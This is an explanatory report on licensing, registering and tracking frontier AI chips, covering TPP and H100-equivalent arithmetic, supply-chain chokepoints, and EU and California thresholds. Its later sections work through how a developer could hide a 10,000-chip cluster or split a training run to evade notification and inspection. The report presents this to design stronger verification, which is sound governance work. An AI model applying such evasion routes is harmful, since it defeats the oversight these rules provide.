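# Licensing and tracking frontier AI chips, and what later AI oversight needs from them

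## What are frontier AI chips, and how is their power measured?

Frontier AI chips are the most powerful processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence systems. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Researchers and officials have also proposed requiring licences to buy the chips or join them into large clusters, keeping official records of who holds them, and checking where they are. Supporters see these measures as groundwork for later rules on how companies train, test and deploy AI, because a developer could ignore such rules unnoticed if the authorities didn't know what hardware it had. Critics object that licensing could shut out competitors, concentrate power, or give firms control over their own regulator, objections that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.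 It is also far from obvious that knowing where a chip is makes the AI running on it safer. Both disputes depend on quantities of computing power, so this section first explains the hardware and the units used to measure it.

### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by the weights and adds up the results. To train the network, it repeats this many times and adjusts the weights slightly each time. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with many small arithmetic units can do them simultaneously. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, gives this as the reason graphics processing units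 (GPUs) are far more effective at AI work than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. GPUs began as chips for drawing images, and their breakthrough in AI came in about 2010–2012, according to Sastry and colleagues. These researchers reserve the term "AI chip" for high-end data-centre products, but they warn that consumer chips such as gaming cards, which do the same kind of arithmetic, may become powerful enough for uses that export controls are supposed to prevent.

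The usual point of reference is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia lists its main version with 80 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of up to 700 watts. A single H100 cannot train a frontier model, and the most immediate obstacle is memory. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 H100s before training began. Time is the larger obstacle. At a realistic speed, one H100 would need centuries for a large training run, as calculated below.

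Developers therefore divide the job among thousands of chips. Each chip handles part of the model or part of the data, and the chips exchange results before the next step. A chip does no useful arithmetic while it waits for results from other chips, so the chips need fast connections. Nvidia's link between H100s carries 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 for the standard connector inside a server. A fast network such as InfiniBand connects the servers to each other.

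A cluster is a group of many AI chips with fast connections between them, so that they can work on one job. Definitions differ on how far apart the chips can be. Sastry and colleagues count any computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart, though they note that developers usually keep the chips together to avoid communication losses. US export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs, are narrower. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that a "supercomputer" typically has thousands of cores in one location on a high-speed network, and that computers connected over the internet across long distances do not qualify. If a developer split one training job between two distant sites, the sites would form a single cluster under the wider definition. Under the narrower one, they would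 probably count separately, and each might be too small to trigger a rule.

### FLOP, TPP and H100-equivalents

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs per second. The difference is that between distance and speed: a training run takes a certain number of FLOP, and a chip works at a certain number of FLOP/s. (Chipmakers muddy this by writing "FLOPS" for the speed. A teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second.)

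Speed also depends on how many bits each number has. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, because shorter, less precise numbers take less work, so a count of operations per second is ambiguous without a bit length. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force, called for reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second but did not specify a bit length. That threshold is about 101,000 H100s counted in 16-bit operations, or about 50,500 counted in 8-bit operations.

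Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's power, deals with the ambiguity by multiplying the two quantities. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of "multiply-accumulate" steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can theoretically perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet figures already include that doubling, so TPP can be calculated by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. In the agency's example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second both give a TPP of 4,800, which is one of the thresholds it uses to decide which chips it controls.

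For the H100 there is a trap. Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, with an asterisk. The footnote on Nvidia's datasheet explains that the starred figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data, and that the speeds are half as high without it. The export rule counts only the full, or dense, calculation. So the right figure is about 989 trillion operations per second, and

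989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit mode gives the same score (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). At 64 bits, a precision meant for scientific simulation, the H100 reaches 67 teraFLOPS and would score only 4,288, but the rule uses the highest score across all bit lengths. Anyone who overlooked the asterisk would get nearly 31,700. That mistake has legal consequences because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of some exports to China, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000.

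TPP measures only arithmetic performance. The H200, which Nvidia introduced in 2024, differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which does not affect its TPP. The 2026 rule therefore adds a separate limit on how fast data can move between memory and processor.

Analysts add up a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, bases the conversion on peak dense 8-bit operations per second. The table gives the TPP and H100-equivalent of the H100 and three of its rivals. The TPP figures are calculated by simple multiplication from the speeds reported there.

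| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780–800 | 12,500–12,800 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 650 | about 10,400 | about 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 4,500–6,400 | 0.28–0.40 |

These figures are uncertain. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so You et al. assume that it is about twice the 16-bit speed. The 910B comes in several variants, and its published range extends from below the 4,800 threshold to above it. The two measures can also rank chips differently. A hypothetical chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has no faster 8-bit mode would have a TPP of 16,000, slightly above the H100's, but would count as only about half an H100-equivalent.

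### Where the H100 stands in late 2026

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip or an important product. Nvidia followed it with the H200, then from late 2024 with the B200 and B300 of its Blackwell generation. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. You et al. suspect that H100 production had ended or become insignificant by late 2025.

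Newer chips cost more and perform better. In 2025, an H100 or H200 cost $22,000–30,000, while a Blackwell chip in its most common configuration cost $33,000–42,000 for the B200 and $38,000–49,000 for the B300, according to estimates by You et al. On an April 2026 benchmark that Nvidia cites, generating a million tokens (fragments of words) with one model cost about 9 cents on an H100 and 2 cents on a B200. The two chips ran different software, so not all of the gap comes from the hardware, and Nvidia has an interest in the comparison.

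Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had sold four million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025. These chips remain useful for training even after newer ones arrive, and any scheme that covered only new sales would miss them. The H100 is also still used as a unit for measuring computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative world sales of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

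Even a simple count of chips depends on what counts as one chip. Nvidia claimed to have sold six million Blackwell GPUs, but it had counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package. You et al. therefore read the figure as three million chips in the ordinary sense. An official register would have to specify which definition it uses for its totals to be meaningful.

### From chips to training runs

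The amount of computing that goes into training a model follows from four numbers:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The third term is needed because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. Chips wait for data and for one another, and sometimes they fail.

Take 1,000 H100s that run for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, on 16-bit numbers. Suppose they achieve 40% of their peak, a share chosen here for illustration:

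1,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The same 1,000 chips would need almost ten months to reach that threshold, and a single chip would need about 800 years. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order, a developer would need roughly 97,500 H100s for a month. At full load, those chips would draw 68 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

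A regulator can use the formula without knowing all four terms. If it knows only that a firm has 1,000 H100s, it can set the achieved share to 100% and conclude that the firm cannot perform more than about 2.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations in 30 days, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. This upper limit covers only the chips the regulator knows about. Regulators depend on firms to report how much computation they actually performed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

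### When a government can act, and how

Sastry and colleagues divide the life of an AI model into design, training, enhancement (further, usually much cheaper, training that makes the model more useful) and deployment. For regulation a slightly different division is more convenient. It starts earlier, with the hardware, and treats testing as a stage of its own:

1. Acquiring hardware. A developer buys, imports or rents chips and links them into a cluster. A government can refuse the sale or attach conditions to it.
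2. Training. The developer uses the cluster to produce a model. A government can demand notice of any run above a compute threshold, meaning an amount of computing power above which a rule applies. Thresholds can also apply to a single chip or to a cluster.
3. Testing. The developer or an outside body probes the model for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute does this before release, by agreement with the companies.
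4. Deployment. The model goes into use. A government can require reports of serious incidents, for example, or restrict who gets access.

Rules at the last three stages are called "later-stage rules" because they apply after the hardware has changed hands. The stages overlap because developers test models during training and often continue training them after release. The same chips can also serve more than one stage. Sastry and colleagues estimate that most AI computing now goes into running models for users, and much of the hardware used for this could also train new models.

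Three instruments apply to the hardware itself, and public debate often confuses them. Licensing means that someone must get official permission before exporting, buying, clustering or using chips for a stated purpose. Under the 2026 US rule on exports to China, for example, the exporter must certify that the exports will not cause delays for American customers, the buyer must screen its own remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country. Nearly all of these steps happen before delivery.

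A chip registry would record each chip's identity, owner and location, and would be updated at every transfer. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international one. A registry need not forbid anything. Its weakness is that it relies on people to report each change accurately.

Tracking means continuing to check on a chip after its sale, through inspectors or signals from the chip itself. It includes location verification, which is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Even successful tracking does not show who is using a chip, because many large systems are available remotely through cloud services (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Epoch AI maintains separate datasets on chip sales and chip owners, and it added another on users in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, because data on one does not answer questions about the others.

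Suppose a firm obtains a licence for 1,000 H100s and registers them all. A year later it secretly sells 200 to a broker, who ships them to a buyer the licence does not allow. This is diversion, and the 200 chips are now undeclared hardware. The licence was properly granted and the registry still lists 1,000 chips at the original address, so the authority will not discover that only 800 remain until it checks again. Until then, it overestimates the firm's training capacity by a quarter and has no estimate of the new owner's capacity, which is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month on the assumptions used above.

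## Why control chips rather than finished models?

The 200 chips that the firm in this example secretly sold may be hard to find, but each can be in only one place at a time. By contrast, a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the trillion-weight model from the earlier example in under half an hour, and the owner would still have the original. Each copy needs 25 H100s to run, so the 200 chips could run eight copies, whereas a 10^26 FLOP training run would need nearly 100,000 H100s for a month.

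This asymmetry is the main argument for regulating hardware. Sastry and colleagues base their case on computing hardware being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and on its concentrated supply chain.

### The four properties

Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of chips, along with the buildings, power and cooling to run them. Data and algorithms leave no comparable physical trace. Data centres with more than 100 megawatts of power are conspicuous, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 existed in 2023. Most are probably easy to spot in satellite images, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site, and the images don't show what the chips are computing.

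Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip also has limited capacity, so one user's work displaces another's. Neither is true of published data and algorithms. The US government, for example, tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Model weights fall in between. A company can keep them secret, but hackers or insiders can steal them, and a developer who has published them can't take them back.

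Chips are also easy to quantify because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Talent, another input that a government might want to track, is harder to measure because citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher will invent. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a state can control where people work. A chip count measures how much computing someone can do, but it is only weak evidence of what the resulting model will be able to do.

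Sastry and colleagues score each input on all four properties, using their own judgement rather than measurements. Hardware is the only input rated "high" on every property. But trained models also get a "high" for concentration, and only tens of organisations work at the frontier, so one could argue for regulating those organisations and their models instead of chips.

Sastry and colleagues expect any system to include rules on deployment, but they give two reasons why those rules would not be enough for the most severe risks. First, regulators would struggle to find every copy of a model, especially a stolen one, because each copy needs so little hardware. Second, even small-scale use may cause disproportionate harm. If someone uses a single copy to design a pathogen, the design can spread without the model. A model that a company uses only internally could also cause harm, perhaps more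 easily if it has access to the company's private code and the model's own weights.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds the condition that computing power must be necessary for frontier AI. Otherwise, restricting chips would achieve nothing, however easy they were to detect and count. The board notes that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which is about a millionfold increase.

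### Where the supply chain narrows

Chip production depends on lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. A government that blocks their sale can limit what another country can manufacture for years, although this doesn't help it locate existing chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines. According to Epoch AI, its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips.

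The next step is fabrication, which TSMC in Taiwan dominates. In the second quarter of 2026, it had 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, according to the TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips. For the most advanced AI chips, the UN board puts TSMC's share at about 90%.

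A government with influence over TSMC could get it to report how many wafers each customer orders, or to refuse certain orders. It would need to be selective, because Apple is one of TSMC's largest customers and a general restriction would also affect phone production. Even with only one factory owner to watch, it would also need to know who each order is really for. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei evaded export controls by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

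AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Three companies supply nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The United States bars all three from selling HBM to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before the restriction took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

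Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC is central at this stage too. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that the company has raised its capacity target for CoWoS, the packaging method that leading AI chips use, to 125,000 wafers a month. Packaging is the first stage that yields a complete AI chip to count, so it would be a natural place to start a registry. A 2023 article in Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, notes that manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, and that fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could then produce them.

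The companies that design the chips usually sell them too. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%, but their sources date from 2021 to 2023, and the figure excludes the custom chips that Google and Amazon design. A designer knows its first customer, so a government can require a licence for each sale. After that, chips may pass through server makers, resellers and cloud companies, and the number of parties to watch grows quickly. Controls near the start of this chain involve few companies but affect many harmless products. Later controls can be more precise, though they are easier to evade.

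### Why act before any harm occurs?

The economic argument for early control is that an AI developer would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe. The cost that falls on others is called an externality. The usual remedy is liability, which makes whoever causes the damage pay for it, but this works less well when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can spend $3 billion on a safety measure that reduces the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. (All of these numbers are invented.) The measure prevents an expected loss of

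0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion

so it is well worth its price to society. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it has. Its own expected saving is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

and it would be better off financially if it skipped the measure. A perfectly fair court that held the company liable for every dollar would not change this. Liability would induce the company to spend up to $1 billion on a precaution that is worth $20 billion to everyone.

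A court also rules after the harm is done, when compensation can't bring back the dead, and it may be unable to establish which model or which copy was responsible. Criminals and hostile states that steal a model have even less reason to worry about a lawsuit.

This is a good argument for acting beforehand, but it doesn't by itself favour chips, because compulsory insurance or a requirement to get approval before training a model would also act beforehand. Chips are easier to control in practice because few companies make them and a would-be violator can't copy them. International law already controls the inputs to some dangerous technologies. Sastry and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

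The disadvantage is that licensing takes time and money from buyers of AI chips, most of whom are not about to cause a catastrophe. If a licensing scheme cost $5 billion a year, it would have to reduce the annual chance of the $2 trillion catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points to break even. On these numbers, someone who thinks the annual chance is one in ten thousand should reject even a scheme that worked perfectly, while someone who thinks it is 2% should accept one that removed an eighth of the risk. There is no agreed estimate of that chance. Sastry and colleagues themselves recommend leaving out small-scale computing and using hardware controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

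### Three motives for the same instrument

People who support chip controls often want different things from them. Some want to deny a rival state a military advantage. This goal has been a large part of the motivation for US policy towards China, and it leads to rules based on the buyer's country. Because the goal depends on the gap between the two sides, such rules can leave domestic companies free to buy as many chips as they like. The goal may even be a reason to help them buy more.

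Others want to keep AI away from terrorists and criminals, wherever they live. To do that, a regulator needs to know who the user is and what they intend to do, and it has to cover rented chips as well as sales. Licensing hardware is a fairly weak tool for this purpose. It may prevent a criminal group from training its own frontier model, but not from running a stolen one on 25 chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that small, specialised models can be dangerous even without much computing power.

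A third group wants to slow or stop the most dangerous training runs, including those of leading American companies. That would require a limit on the size of a cluster or training run, whatever the developer's nationality, and probably an international agreement so that the work does not move abroad. Ansari describes several such proposals, including a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine caps on the number of operations with licences and chip registries, and a treaty on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

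The table applies each motive to three imaginary requests. Running at 40% of peak speed, as assumed earlier, 500 H100s would take about 16 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, and 30 would take about 270 years.

| Motive | US developer buys 100,000 H100s for one training run | Chinese university buys 500 | Unidentified customer rents 30 in an allied country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny a rival military advantage | Approve | Refuse | Check for links to the rival |
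| Prevent misuse | Approve if the model will be secure | Approve if the purpose is harmless | Refuse until the customer is known |
| Slow or stop the most dangerous training | Refuse or impose a cap | Approve | Approve |

No column has the same answer in every row. A law that only requires a licence for large chip purchases therefore leaves open the main question of what the licensing authority should try to achieve. The *Asterisk* article similarly argues that controls on computing power are compatible with many goals and are only as good as the standards they enforce.

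The motives can also conflict. If the United States cuts a rival off from chips, the rival has more reason to build its own chip industry, and an international limit on training would then have to cover a second supply chain. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which export controls that are too strict backfire in this way, while controls that are too lenient allow persistent evasion.

### Will the supply chain stay concentrated?

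*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. It gives three reasons. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets for China. Developers can increasingly improve their models through better algorithms instead of more computing power, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown. And countries benefit from AI by using it throughout the economy, where smaller models on less advanced chips may be good enough.

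The last of these matters for economic competition but has little bearing on whether a government can stop a dangerous training run. Smuggling could be a reason to improve tracking as easily as a reason to give up. Instead of relying on export controls alone, Chatham House proposes adding compute thresholds for training, limits on who can query powerful models and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud users. The thresholds and cloud checks still depend on oversight of hardware, and Sastry and colleagues don't think hardware controls are sufficient either, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

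Chinese production challenges the concentration argument more directly. Before the export controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero. Huang is not a neutral source, since his company lost those sales, but Chinese suppliers have clearly grown. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites a Morgan Stanley projection that Huawei will have 62% of the domestic market in 2026 and its competitor Cambricon 14%.

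Advocates of export controls reply that this growth is small next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so in computing power Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even with the values most favorable to Huawei in Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure is only 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes looser controls, uses assumptions meant to be generous to Huawei and puts its output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

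Memory is the main reason Huawei can't make more AI chips. SMIC could probably produce enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calculates that a third of this would yield millions of Ascend processor dies. High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, 510,000 contain foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, half use a slower type of memory, and only 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories.

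Even that number could be too high. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce high-bandwidth memory in volume, although the largest, CXMT, was reportedly making early runs. But CXMT is quickly learning to make ordinary memory. Counterpoint Research shows its share of the world market rising from 4% to 10% in a year.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts depend on factories that don't exist yet, and they could easily be wrong by a large factor.

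Chinese chips have also improved more at running models than at training them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but Huawei still faces a reliance on Nvidia chips for training, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back to Nvidia, Epoch AI reports.

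These answers are convincing if the aim is to keep a rival behind, but much less so if the aim is to prevent dangerous training anywhere, because then the absolute amount of computing power matters and Nvidia's output is irrelevant. Of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents, about 380,000 are in a chip designed mainly for processing users' queries. The other 500,000 would be enough for five clusters, each able to perform 10^26 FLOP in a month, on the same assumptions as before. If Huawei's weaker software halved the speed, there would still be enough for two. In practice, many customers share these chips, and connecting 100,000 of them for one job is a hard engineering problem. But a registry that started at TSMC's packaging plants would miss every processor that SMIC makes.

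Ansari concludes that hardware controls have a limited window of opportunity, and that some of the proposed tools may arrive too late. For example, chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread, according to an estimate Ansari cites. If work began now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. Huawei aims by 2031 to match the transistor density of a far more advanced manufacturing process by stacking layers of circuits.

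## Why do rules on training and deployment depend on knowing where the hardware is?

The European Union and California already regulate the developers of powerful AI models, and neither began by finding out who holds the chips. Companies that sell AI to the public can hardly hide from such rules. The case for tracking hardware is about developers who do want to hide, and it has four steps:

1. An authority can apply a rule on training, testing or deployment only to a model it knows about.
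2. Training a powerful model takes thousands of AI chips for weeks or months.
3. Someone who holds that many chips without the authority's knowledge can train a model, skip the safety tests and run the model on the same chips, and nothing along the way alerts the authority.
4. So an authority can't be confident that every powerful model complies unless it knows where the large stocks of chips are.

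Step 3 is the easiest to dispute. Employees talk, electricity companies notice large customers, and a finished model has little commercial use if nobody knows about it. The argument therefore depends on how well a developer could keep the secret and how much it could do before the secret got out.

### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a company secretly acquires 10,000 H100s. At 2025 prices they cost $220–300 million, and they amount to a quarter of one per cent of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia said it had sold outside China by October 2025. At full load they draw 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, whereas the data centres that are easy to spot from space use more than 100. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, together they perform

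10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^18 FLOP per second

The hidden cluster would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the 10^26 FLOP above which California's SB 53 applies, in

10^25 ÷ (4.0 × 10^18) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

10^26 ÷ (4.0 × 10^18) ≈ 25 million seconds ≈ 290 days

If the company used 8-bit numbers and reached the same share of peak speed, both times would halve. California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a bit length, so the company could cross the law's threshold in less than five months. It could then use the same chips to run 400 copies of a trillion-weight model.

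Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training could let several sites with about 5,000 chips each carry out a large training run together. Two such sites would be enough here, and each would draw only 3.5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres if the violator is a well-resourced state.

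The company would not overtake the leading developers this way. If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every six months, they would triple during the 290 days. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. So the example shows that a fairly modest hidden cluster could produce a model that both laws cover, but not that the model would be the most dangerous in the world.

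### How the EU and California would find out

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so classes it as a model with systemic risk. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of it becoming known that the model will. *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies such early notice on the grounds that developers have to plan training and allocate computing power in advance. A company that schedules a month-long run on 10,000 H100s knows at the start that it will cross the threshold. An honest company should therefore notify the Commission by about day 14, when the run is half finished.

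If the company says nothing, the Commission can still designate the model, either when it "becomes aware" of the model or after an alert from its scientific panel. But somebody has to notice the model first, and Article 52 doesn't require chip sellers or data centres to report anything that would help.

The Commission has strong powers over companies it can identify. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 let the EU's AI Office open investigations, compel companies to provide information and carry out inspections. In late August, the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and by October it was reviewing their replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Receiving these questions doesn't mean a company broke the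 law, but the process shows that enforcement starts with knowing who a company is and where to reach it.

The EU may also change its threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review", though Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt many ordinary models. The company in the example would also have no duty to notify if it planned to train for less than about 290 days.

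California depends even more on what developers disclose. According to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require anyone to register hardware or announce a training run in advance.

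Suppose the company with the hidden cluster has revenue of $100 million. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report while it keeps the model to itself. It must report incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to larger developers. Even for them, the maximum is $1 million per violation, less than half a per cent of what the 10,000 chips cost. State officials would probably learn of the model only if the company reported an incident, or if an employee or a member of the public told them.

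California's legislators seem to have recognized part of this problem. They instructed the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. If a definition is based on training compute, outsiders will find this difficult to verify without information about the developer's hardware.

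### What a complete check would have to cover

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an inspector would need to establish before concluding that all of a state's or company's large-scale AI activity follows the rules. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND, based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and has not yet been formally peer reviewed. It defines large-scale activity as thousands of AI chips working for several months, which includes the 290-day run in the example.

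The process starts with organisations confidentially declaring the large clusters they own and what they use them for. A declaration can be false, or it can truthfully describe something the rules forbid. It can also leave out secret work on a cluster that inspectors know about, or leave out a cluster they don't know about. Baker and colleagues propose a separate check for each of these four problems. The table shows what would happen if a company declared its other clusters truthfully but hid the 10,000 H100s.

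| What inspectors verify | What they examine | Result for the company with 10,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work took place as described | Records and partial re-runs of declared training and use | Passes, because its declarations are true |
| Declared work follows the rules | Tests of declared models, data and code | Passes, because nobody tests the hidden model |
| Known clusters do no secret work | Total activity of the known chips | Passes, because the secret work is elsewhere |
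| No clusters are hidden | Sites, and the movements of chips from factory to disposal | Fails, if inspectors find the chips |

If all four findings are correct, every large-scale use complies, but in practice inspectors can only be more or less confident of each. Someone who plans a violation will choose the route on which they are least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues judge the whole system by its weakest check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations, 80% of declared violations and 70% of secret work on known clusters, but only 20% of hidden clusters. A rational violator would hide a cluster and face a 20% risk of detection. Raising the other three figures to 99% would be expensive and would not change that risk.

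A hidden cluster undermines other checks, such as Scher and Thiergart's method for ruling out large training runs. Inspectors would add up the hours that a data centre's chips had available, subtract the hours they could match to permitted work, and see whether enough remained for a violation. A known cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, the remaining 720,000 are enough for about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. That calculation is sound for the known cluster, but if the company has a hidden cluster of the same size, it leaves out another 7.2 million chip-hours.

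A violator could also split the work between clusters. If a rule forbids untested training above 10^26 FLOP, a developer might secretly perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a known cluster and another 5 × 10^25 on a hidden one. The total breaks the rule, but inspectors who looked only for single violations above 10^26 would miss both parts. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, for example by halving the threshold for each check.

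Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors should track chips rather than electricity, data or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space. A list of hardware is also less sensitive than an account of what the hardware does. Reports on its use would include model weights and training code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets, but a competitor gains little from knowing where a data centre is. An enemy might use the list to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

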